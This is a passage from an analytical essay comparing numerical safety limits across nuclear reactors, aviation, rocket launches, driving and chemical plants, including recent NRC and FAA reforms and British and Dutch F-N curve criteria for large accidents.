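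The calculated figures are also uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry, has compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In Watts Bar's original assessment, an accident there was about 13 times more likely than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two.

### Public concern and everyday risk

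In its 1986 statement, the NRC said it wanted people living or working near a reactor to be able to go about their daily lives without special concern about it, and it considered an addition of 0.1 per cent small enough for that. It also wanted nuclear power to pose no greater total risk to society than competing ways of generating electricity, chiefly coal.

The commissioners wrote that severe core damage could erode public confidence in nuclear power and make the industry's future less predictable, as Three Mile Island had done. This was a reason to prevent core damage even when the containment would protect people living nearby. They did not treat fear of reactors as a reason for a stricter health goal.

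I doubt the comparison could have reassured many people. The accidents in the baseline include car crashes and falls, which are familiar, kill a few people at a time and often leave the victim some control. Many people in the psychologists' surveys saw nuclear power as a possible catastrophe. Someone living near a plant can accept that the average risk is tiny and still worry about a disaster.

### Nuclear power compared with coal

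Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, in *Electricity generation and health* (2007), estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), nearly all from air pollution, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data later estimated 0.03 for nuclear power, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

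The nuclear figure depends heavily on how many cancer deaths one attributes to Chernobyl, which is uncertain because scientists can't detect a small increase among the cancers that would have occurred anyway. Lisbeth Gronlund, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated in 2011 that the accident would eventually cause about 27,000 cancer deaths worldwide. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so her estimate would add 0.27 deaths per terawatt-hour, and coal would still be about 80 times as deadly.

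Germany's nuclear phase-out shows what can happen when a country acts on its fear of reactors. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and scheduled the rest for closure. The last ones shut in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data and machine learning to predict how much each power plant would have run in the early years of the phase-out if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost output, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from deaths.

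The study compared the phase-out with a scenario in which Germany kept its reactors and still added the new wind and solar power, and so burned less coal. Defenders of the phase-out correctly point out that German wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank, but this doesn't rebut the comparison. A better objection is that the estimated number of deaths depends on how harmful small increases in pollution are assumed to be, which is uncertain in much the same way as the harm from low doses of radiation.

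Suppose that, without the closures, ten reactors would have kept running, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year. Together they would have one such accident every 1,000 years on average. To justify the closures on deaths alone, that accident would have to kill 1.1 million people, because 1,100 pollution deaths a year add up to that number over 1,000 years.

### Catastrophes, evacuation and land

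Critics of such comparisons reply that a good average so far is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, and they are right about the statistics. If an accident that killed 100,000 people happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, there would be about an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 20,000. Such accidents would add an average of one death per reactor-year, or about 0.13 per terawatt-hour, which is four times Ritchie's figure for nuclear power. But nuclear power would be as deadly as European coal only if accidents of that size happened about once in 500 reactor-years, in which case there would have been about 40 by now. The record therefore shows that reactors are safer than coal, although it is too short to prove that they meet the NRC's goals.

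Death counts also leave out most of the harm at Fukushima. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and Japanese authorities attribute about 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and the hardship that followed, many of them among the elderly. The government has acknowledged one death from radiation. Analysts count only radiation deaths against the NRC's goals, so an accident like this could happen quite often without breaching the first goal.

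The goals don't cover contaminated land either. In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer, but proposed no limit because it had no sound basis for choosing one. The NRC staff confirmed in 2001 that the goals do not address environmental considerations.

The goals also don't depend on how many people live nearby, because they limit the average risk to each neighbour. Frederick Bernthal, one of the commissioners, objected in 1986 that a reactor in New York's Central Park could therefore meet them. He wanted a limit on societal risk, the total risk to the country, as well, but the NRC's numbers cover only individual risk.

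Counting these losses narrows the gap in the German case but doesn't clearly close it. The Japanese government expects Fukushima to cost more than 20 trillion yen, or very roughly $200 billion. One such accident in 1,000 years would cost an average of $200 million a year, far less than even the lower estimate for the phase-out. If the true chance of an accident were ten times higher, the average would be $2 billion a year, which is close to that estimate. The conclusion therefore depends on how far one trusts the calculated probabilities, and on whether losing a region does harm that the monetary cost leaves out.

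Some of the harm from evacuation may come from overestimating the danger of radiation. In 2017, Ian Waddington and colleagues compared the life expectancy people gained by moving away with the cost of moving them, and concluded that none of the long-term relocation after Fukushima was justified. Their method put no value on peace of mind.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to license reactors faster and rewrite many of its rules. The NRC was already working on Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors that Congress had ordered in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act. Part 53 took effect in April 2026. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, explains that applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets. *Part 53*, from the Breakthrough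 Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, complains that the rules still contain no clear definition of "safe enough". The rules refer to the 1986 health goals but do not make them binding, and the institute expects most applicants to use established benchmarks anyway. The rules also let some applicants justify a site in a more populated area by weighing the risks to society against the benefits.

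Other changes concern the speed of licensing. In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year, without changing the standards applicants must meet, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the NRC announced that the advisory committee that drafted the 1980 trial goals would focus on novel designs and significant safety issues.

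The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. NRC rules set maximum doses and also require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty much like Britain's ALARP. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. According to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, the executive order told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the model.

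In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep the dose limits. In place of ALARA, operators would take stricter precautions as a worker's potential dose approached the limit (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the NRC would also keep the linear model, which the executive order had criticised. An earlier internal draft would also have loosened some of the dose limits (Camacho 2026, *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard*).

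By a rough calculation, the NRC's dose limits would allow high risks without ALARA. The limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year. On the linear model, with the usual estimate of a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, a year at that limit carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 25 times the safety goal for cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency has long held nuclear plants to a quarter of that dose, which still carries a risk above the goal. The limit for workers is 50 millisieverts a year, which gives a risk of 1 in 400 for each year of exposure, well above the 1 in 1,000 that HSE treats as the most a worker should face. Reactor workers with measurable doses receive about 1 millisievert a year on average, so most of their protection comes from staying far below the limit. The dispute is about whether they would stay there without ALARA.

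The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the change removes ambiguity and does not lower the bar on safety, and McDermott reports that the NRC expects its remaining standards and industry practice to keep exposure low. But in its draft analysis, the NRC acknowledges that the rule would allow workers more exposure, with possible health effects "of unknown magnitude" (quoted in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework*, 2026). Critics also see a contradiction in keeping the linear model while dropping the duty that follows from it. The contradiction is only partial, because even if every dose does some harm, avoiding the smallest ones may cost more than it is worth. However, ALARA already allowed for that by requiring only that doses be kept as low as "reasonably" achievable.

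The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees. The NRC took comments on its own proposal until the end of August 2026, and speakers at a meeting that AIP covered expected the final rules in November.

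## Airliners, private planes, rockets and cars

Aviation regulators started from how often planes were already crashing, whereas the NRC set its limits as a small fraction of the risks people already run. Their best-known limit requires each equipment failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, tolerates such failures 1,000 times as often in the smallest private planes. It also licenses rockets that carry tourists, but sets no numerical limit on the risk to those aboard.

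### One in a billion flight hours

The airliner limit applies to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a failure or combination of failures that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the plane. Federal rules require every such condition to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for manufacturers, interprets this as an average chance of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour.

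British regulators worked out the number when they were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that the plane's own systems caused 10 per cent of them. The systems of a new plane should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the chances of every possible failure to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that a plane had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

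1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since, because it considers airliners' safety record acceptable. But the accident rate behind them is out of date. Airlines worldwide now have very roughly one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours, so the same calculation today would give a limit about ten times stricter.

The FAA says these numbers are not accident-rate goals, and a rough calculation shows why they would be poor ones. If airlines flew 5,000 planes of one type for 25 years, at 3,000 hours a year each, the fleet would fly 375 million hours. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 31 per cent chance of happening at least once, and a hundred such conditions would cause about 37 accidents. The limit is tolerable in practice because most failure conditions are much rarer than it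 requires.

Manufacturers must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. They usually do this with backups. If a main device and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the crew checks both before every short flight, the chance of losing both in the same hour is about 1 in 10 billion. If mechanics check the backup only every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5 per cent chance that it has already failed unnoticed, and the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 20 million per hour, 50 times the limit. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. Manufacturers must also look for causes that could disable both devices at once, such as a fire or a shared design error.

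The calculation also depends on how the manufacturer classifies a failure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause software to push the plane's nose down. Boeing had classed this malfunction as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds, so the ban on single failures didn't apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA included this in its 2024 guidance.

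### Why small planes have looser limits

The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), which is still in use, divides smaller planes into four classes. The table gives the highest average chance per flight hour allowed for each failure condition. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people. A "hazardous" failure may seriously injure or kill an occupant.

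| Class | Typical plane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| III | Over 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| IV | Commuter plane | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

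Airliners have the same limits as Class IV, so the gap between the smallest planes and airliners grows with the severity of the failure, from 10 times for major failures to 1,000 times for catastrophic ones. For minor failures, such as a slight increase in the pilot's workload, every class has the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

The FAA reached the Class I limit by the same steps as the British regulators, but with different inputs:

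| Step | Airliners | Class I planes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accident rate per flight hour | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share due to the plane's systems | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Allowance for all the systems together | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Assumed catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Limit for each condition | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The factor of 1,000 thus overstates the difference in risk to the people on board. A factor of 10 comes from the simpler plane having fewer things that can go catastrophically wrong. For the systems as a whole, the FAA tolerates 100 times as much risk, and all of that comes from the worse accident record of small planes. (The starting rates are not quite comparable either, since the one for small planes covers only flights in poor visibility.)

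The FAA also argues that a stricter limit could make small planes more dangerous. Pilots' decisions cause most small-plane accidents, often because the pilot has lost track of the terrain or the weather. Terrain warnings, moving maps and better displays can prevent some of these accidents, but proving that such equipment meets an airliner's standard is expensive. After the FAA introduced the four classes in 1999, a demonstration programme in Alaska found that planes with new cockpit equipment had fewer accidents. The FAA says that many such installations would have cost too much under a single strict standard.

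This argument justifies loosening the limit, but only up to a point. American private flying has about seven fatal accidents per million hours. Suppose a new display would prevent a tenth of them, or 0.7 per million hours, but would itself cause one fatal accident in 10 million hours, or 0.1 per million. Installing it would prevent a net 0.6 fatal accidents per million hours, so a limit that made it too expensive to install would lead to more deaths. But if the display caused one fatal accident per million hours, as the Class I limit could allow, it would cause more fatal accidents than it prevented.

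Private flying remains far more dangerous than airline flying. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates that general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying and includes helicopters, had 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in the 2024 fiscal year, down from 0.95 in 2019. At the 2024 rate, a pilot who flies 100 hours a year has about a 1 in 1,500 chance each year of being in a fatal accident, which is not far below HSE's limit for workers. The rate has continued to fall. In August 2026, GAJSC (2026), a joint government and industry safety committee, put it at 0.52 for the fiscal year so far, against a target of 0.91.

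### People under a rocket

The FAA sets two limits on the risk that commercial rocket launches pose to people on the ground (*Safety criteria*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury from any one launch. The expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the whole public must also stay below 1 per 10,000 launches.

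Analysts find the expected number of casualties by adding up everyone's individual chances. If 10,000 people live under a flight path and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of becoming a casualty, the expected number is 10,000 × 1/100,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. That puts the launch at the collective limit, although each person's risk is only a hundredth of the individual limit. Frederick Bernthal complained that a reactor in Central Park could meet the NRC's safety goals, but a launch pad there would be very unlikely to meet the FAA's collective limit.

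People who work for other operators at the launch site may face an individual risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit for the public. HSE also allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public. As a group, however, the launch site workers may face only twice the expected number of casualties allowed for the public.

Operators must separately guard against accidents that could injure many people. One way is to be able to end the flight if the rocket goes off course, usually by destroying it. Another is to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average. In November 2026 the FAA proposed an easier test for spacecraft that fall out of orbit naturally, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). Operators could instead show that the craft would break into pieces too small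 and scattered for one event to injure several people. The FAA expects this test to be equally safe and to save about 60 hours of engineering per application. The proposal is open for comment until 9 December.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wants as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. The limits apply to each launch, so 10,000 launches at the collective limit would mean one expected casualty a year.

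The FAA did have a yearly limit for aircraft until 2026. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that it let no more than 6,412 aircraft a year cross the outer parts of the zones where debris might fall. The cap gave the FAA 95 per cent confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. If that means a 5 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident in that time, the yearly chance was about 1 in 1,600, or about 1 in 10 million for each crossing. In June the FAA removed the cap but kept the most dangerous parts of the zones closed. Ten times as many crossings, at the same risk per crossing, would raise the yearly chance to about 1 in 160. There are now many more launches, but airline passengers have no more choice about their exposure to debris, or control over it, than before.

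### People inside a rocket

Congress has barred the FAA from writing most safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft until 1 January 2028. It imposed the ban in 2004, originally for eight years. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) says the aim was to let a young industry develop with fewer regulatory burdens. Companies must tell everyone aboard about the risks in writing, but there is no numerical limit on the risk.

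The ban has exceptions. The FAA can set requirements for the crew, because people on the ground depend on the crew for their safety. It can also restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of death or serious injury.

No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial spaceflight, though a test flight in 2014 killed a pilot. There have been too few flights to estimate the risk well. NASA lost a Space Shuttle on 2 of 135 missions, or about 1 in 70. If a tourist faced the same risk, it would be roughly 15,000 times the limit for a person on the ground. Starr proposed a much smaller ratio, with people accepting voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones.

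Whether the industry is ready for rules is in dispute. In 2023 the FAA said that it was, and the RAND Corporation, which the FAA had hired to review the question, recommended letting the ban expire. In 2025 an industry committee found no urgent need for a new framework while the industry was still at an early stage. The Congressional Research Service notes that a prominent accident could force Congress and the FAA to act quickly, even if they and the industry were not ready.

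### Driving

No American regulator sets a numerical limit on the total risk of driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, and the states license drivers and set speed limits, but neither has to close the roads if deaths reach a certain rate.

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. That rate was the second lowest since records began in 1975, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, down from 1.05 a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. At the 2025 rate, a 90-mile drive has about a 1 in a million chance of killing someone. Averaged over the whole population, the yearly risk of dying on the roads is about 1 in 9,300, slightly above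 HSE's limit for members of the public.

Some road users face far more risk than the average. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), from a transport research group, reports a motorcyclist death rate of 28 per 100 million miles, 36 times that of people in cars. At that rate, someone who rides 3,000 miles a year has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being killed each year, similar to the private pilot's risk. Pedestrians and cyclists accounted for 21 per cent of road deaths in 2025, and many of them were killed by vehicles they did not control.

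### Control, consent, cost and history

If control and consent explained the limits, people with neither would get the most protection and people with both the least.

| Person at risk | Chose the activity? | Controls the danger? | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person near a launch | No | No | 1 in 1 million per launch |
| Airline passenger | Yes | No | 1 in 1 billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition |
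| Pilot of a Class I plane | Yes | Largely | 1 in 1 million flight hours for each such condition |
| Passenger in a Class I plane | Yes | No | Same as the pilot |
| Space tourist | Yes, after a written warning | No | None |
| Driver | Mostly | Partly | None |
| Pedestrian | Hardly | Partly | None |

Some of these rules fit the degree of choice and control people have. Launch rules protect people on the ground and leave space tourists to decide for themselves, and private pilots have a looser limit than airline passengers. But space tourists have the same degree of choice and control as airline passengers, and only the airline passengers have a numerical limit. One real difference is that tourists get a written warning, while few airline passengers ever study the risk. Even so, Congress's stated aim was to help the industry grow. Pedestrians fit even less well, because they have little choice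 about the risk and still have no numerical limit.

History and cost explain more of the difference between planes. The FAA classifies small planes mainly by weight and engines, so a passenger with no control gets the same limit as the pilot. Small planes had a worse accident record when the FAA set the limits, and that alone explains the hundredfold difference in the allowance for their systems. Control may still matter indirectly, if the record was worse partly because private pilots were willing to fly in riskier planes.

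Driving differs from flying partly because no single company is responsible for most of the risk. A manufacturer must satisfy the FAA before it can sell an airliner, whereas road deaths depend heavily on the behaviour of more than 200 million licensed drivers. NHTSA names reckless and impaired driving among the leading causes. The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because the one-in-a-billion limit covers only the plane's systems, and the FAA sets no comparable limit on the total risk of a flight, which includes pilot error and weather.

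Electric air taxis are a useful test because they are small but have no existing fleet whose accident record could set the limit. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. Consent and control may therefore matter more when a regulator writes rules for a new kind of aircraft, though the wish to help a new industry can outweigh them, as it did with space tourism.

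## Chemical plants and accidents that kill many at once

The FAA limits the average number of casualties a rocket launch may cause, and has a separate requirement for accidents that could injure many people. Britain and the Netherlands devised more detailed limits for chemical plants, under which an accident has to be rarer the more people it could kill. On paper, the Dutch limit is 100 times stricter than the British one for an accident that kills 10 people, and 10,000 times stricter for one that kills 1,000.

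### Reading an F-N curve

Both countries drew their limits on F-N curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least N people. Each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, so accidents with one death and accidents with thousands fit on the same graph.

Suppose a chemical works could have three kinds of accident:

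| Accident | Deaths | Yearly chance | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Explosion | 20 | 1 in 1 million | 0.00002 |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00002 |

The curve is easiest to draw from the right, starting with the worst accident. Only the toxic cloud can kill more than 20 people, so the curve is flat at 1 in 10 million from 200 deaths back to 21. At 20 deaths the explosion counts too, and the curve steps up to 1.1 in a million. At 5 deaths, adding the fire raises the curve to just over 1 in 1,000, and it remains at that level back to 1 death.

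The regulator's limit is a straight line on the same graph. A site's curve should in principle never rise above it, according to *Safety Standards*, a chapter in a TU Delft textbook. The line's slope determines how much rarer a deadlier accident must be. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line. With a slope of −2, it must be 100 times rarer.

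### The British and Dutch lines compared

HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident with 50 or more deaths is one point on the graph. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extended the limit to accidents of other sizes with a line through that point with a slope of −1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the British line is F = 0.01/N.

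The Dutch line starts at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and falls with the square of the number of deaths (F = 0.001/N²).

| Deaths (N or more) | British line | Dutch line | Dutch line stricter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 times |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 times |

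Under the Dutch line, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 10,000 times rarer than one that kills 10. Making it 100 times rarer would be enough to keep the average number of deaths equal, so the Dutch line is 100 times stricter than that.

The chemical works in the example easily passes the British test. Even the fire, which comes closest to the line, has only about half the permitted chance of 1 in 500. On the Dutch line, the explosion passes but the toxic cloud fails, because its chance is four times the permitted 1 in 40 million. Yet the explosion and the cloud cause the same number of expected deaths. The fire causes 99 per cent of the total, but the Dutch line doesn't cover it because the fire kills fewer than 10 people.

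A Danish version of the line would cover the fire, because it extends the Dutch formula down to a single death. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) describes a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for an accident with one death, falling a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. An accident with five deaths is therefore permitted only once in 25,000 years. The agency concluded that European practice had converged on limits of this order, although the British slope is clearly different.

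The lines also have less legal force than they appear to. HSE calls a risk above its line "intolerable", but according to the inspectors' guidance it does not compel firms to reduce a risk that is purely societal. It asked them to take the cheaper precautions voluntarily and to make larger changes when they replaced old plant. The Dutch line was a guide value, which local authorities could exceed if they justified the decision.

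This may help explain why land use and levels of risk ended up so similar in the two countries. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared them and found the similarity surprising, given how much the law and history behind the numbers differed. Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble (2011), in *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches*, applied British, French, Dutch and Walloon methods to the same imaginary gas plant. The methods differed greatly, even in the kind of harm they counted, but gave similar results.

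Britain also controls large accidents through planning advice, without using the line. HSE judges most proposed buildings by individual risk, but a supermarket needs different treatment because each shopper is there only briefly and faces a tiny risk, while an accident at a busy time could kill many people. HSE dealt with this in the early 1990s by counting a shop holding 100 people as the equivalent of ten houses.

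### Canvey Island and Dutch gas

The British limit goes back to Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside oil and gas installations. In 1973, United Refineries received permission to build another refinery there. A public inquiry later considered whether to revoke it, and in 1976 ministers asked for a study of all the island's hazardous sites, existing and planned. The employment secretary told Parliament that it was the first such study in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978). The study concluded that the existing plants could keep running and the planned refineries could go ahead if the companies made certain improvements.

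The improvements cut the yearly risk of death from the existing plants from 530 in a million to 130 in a million, according to figures in the IAEA Bulletin's *Risques inhérents aux différentes sources d'énergie*. The lower figure is about 1 in 7,700, still slightly above HSE's later limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 1991 an official committee on dangerous substances used a second Canvey study to set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 500 people. HSE's 2001 limit applies the same frequency to 50 deaths, which makes it ten times stricter. HSE intended it particularly for cases where society has some choice about accepting the hazard, and warned that it might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a football crowd crush.

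The British line is thus based on revealed preference. Ministers were deciding about plants that already existed on one island and would have been expensive to close, so their decision doesn't show they would have accepted the same risk at a new site.

The Dutch government developed its line when it had to decide how close liquefied petroleum gas depots and filling stations could stand to homes. By the early 1980s, the Netherlands was storing growing quantities of the gas and selling it as car fuel. The government took as its reference point a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents killing 10 people, and chose the steeper slope to reflect a special aversion to disasters. It later applied the line to other hazardous plants.

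### What the Netherlands changed in 2024

Before the Dutch Environment and Planning Act took effect on 1 January 2024, authorities compared a site's F-N curve with the guide value and had to account for the result (Post, 2023, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*). The Act replaced this test with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. These show where people indoors would need extra protection to be safe from such an accident, according to *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a briefing from the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management. Authorities still test individual risk, and the usual limit remains 1 in a million a year.

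A council that wants housing near a gas depot now starts with a map. IPLO's *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan*, a government explainer, explains that new buildings in a fire area need protection against radiant heat, the main danger there. The law also created a category of "very vulnerable" buildings, such as hospitals and nursery schools, whose occupants would struggle to escape.

The map shows where people would be in danger, but not how likely the accident is or how many it would kill. Councils therefore don't have to argue over whether a disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or 1 in 40 million, a difference that no accident record could settle. But they also have no national benchmark for how many people are too many. South Holland, the province that contains the port of Rotterdam, has kept a benchmark by writing the old guide value into its own rules, according to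 Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*.

### How much extra weight a large accident deserves

Analysts often express aversion to large accidents by treating the harm from an accident that kills N people as N^α. If α is 1, every death counts equally. The NRC's advisory committee used 1.2 in its trial goals for reactors, and the Dutch slope corresponds to 2. One accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill 10 each if α is 1, about 250 such accidents if α is 1.2, and 10,000 if α is 2.

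A high α gives strange results when money is limited. With α at 2, preventing one accident that kills 100 people is worth 100², or 10,000. Preventing 99 accidents that kill 10 people each is worth 99 × 10², or 9,900. A regulator who followed these values and could afford only one of the two would save 100 people and let 990 die. Dutch authorities used their line for planning, not to divide safety budgets, but anyone who defends the slope as a measure of harm has to accept this result.

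The usual defence of giving extra weight to accidents that kill many at once is that the public wants it. British researchers tested this after a fire at King's Cross station in London killed 31 people in 1987. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the main study, which London Underground commissioned. In 1994 the researchers questioned 30 discussion groups of people who used both the Underground and cars. Of the 222 who answered, 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 per cent disagreed.

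The participants then chose between two schemes that would prevent equal numbers of deaths. Of the participants, 46 per cent preferred the scheme against small accidents, 23 per cent preferred the scheme against large ones, and the rest thought them equally good. Those with a preference also said how many fewer deaths their preferred scheme could prevent, or how many more the other would have to prevent, before they considered the two equal. On average, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident.

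Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) concluded in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* that people valued safety on the Underground more highly than safety on the roads. They attributed the difference entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and none of it to the possibility of a catastrophe.

The researchers later decided they had averaged the answers badly. If half of a group values A twice as highly as B, and the other half values B twice as highly as A, the ratios of A to B average 1.25, and so do the ratios of B to A. With a method that avoids this problem, the value for large accidents fell from 0.98 to 0.79, and the value for the Underground compared with the roads fell from 1.51 to 1.16. The correction strengthens the finding about large accidents but greatly reduces the premium that Jones-Lee and Loomes had attributed to control.

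Later studies found only slightly more aversion. In 1998, 20 per cent of participants wanted rail safety to take priority over road safety because trains can have large accidents. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, a follow-up study put the share at 23 per cent. In two national surveys in 2006, with about 3,000 people in total, respondents valued preventing a death in a large collision caused by a signal failure 1.18 times as much as preventing a single death. With α at 2, each death in a ten-death accident would count ten times as much as a death on its own. A ratio of 1.18 for an accident of that size corresponds to an α of about 1.07.

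In 2003, Britain's railways accordingly began to use a single value for preventing a death in any accident, the same value used for road safety. British Rail had introduced a higher value in 1994 for cases where many people were at risk or passengers had little control. That value was £2 million, 2.8 times the figure for other cases, and was based on expert opinion about what made accidents worse.

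Defenders of a premium can object that many participants doubted that spending could prevent large accidents, because the causes are so hard to predict. That could explain why they chose the scheme against small accidents, but not why two-thirds denied that a large accident is worse. A stronger objection is that the London study covered accidents with about 25 to 30 deaths, while the Dutch line is strictest for accidents that kill hundreds or thousands. The participants were also travellers who benefited from the trains, whereas many neighbours of a chemical plant don't benefit from it. The studies are therefore good evidence against a large premium for train crashes, but weaker evidence about a toxic cloud over a town.

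### Accidents as signals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, rejected N^α for a different reason. Accidents are also signals of future trouble, which a count of deaths leaves out. Three Mile Island had no known deaths, so the formula gives zero harm for any positive α, yet the accident changed how Americans judged other reactors.

The same applies to chemical plants. If a tank leaks without hurting anyone, but investigators find the same fault in hundreds of other tanks, the leak may deserve more attention than an explosion that kills 20 people through a well-understood mistake. Slovic and colleagues proposed that analysts trace the probable consequences of an accident, such as closures and new rules, and count them directly.

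HSE gives large accidents more weight because of the wider damage they do to society. If Slovic and colleagues are right, that damage is real but the death toll is a poor measure of it. However, engineers can estimate how many people a toxic cloud would kill, but they can hardly predict what a future accident will reveal. A regulator who needs a limit before building starts may have to settle for the estimated death toll.

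### Whether a line is the right test

Someone who wants to give large accidents extra weight can still object to using an F-N line as the limit. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that F-N limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

Both faults come from judging a site by the worst point on its curve. A site whose only possible accident would kill 100 people, with a yearly chance of 1 in 9,000, fails the British test, which permits at most 1 in 10,000 for an accident that size. That site kills 0.011 people a year on average. A second site's curve runs exactly along the British line, up to accidents that kill 1,000. It passes, although it kills an average of 0.075 people a year, nearly seven times as many. Aversion to large accidents can't justify this result, because with α at 2 the second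 site is about 18 times worse than the first.

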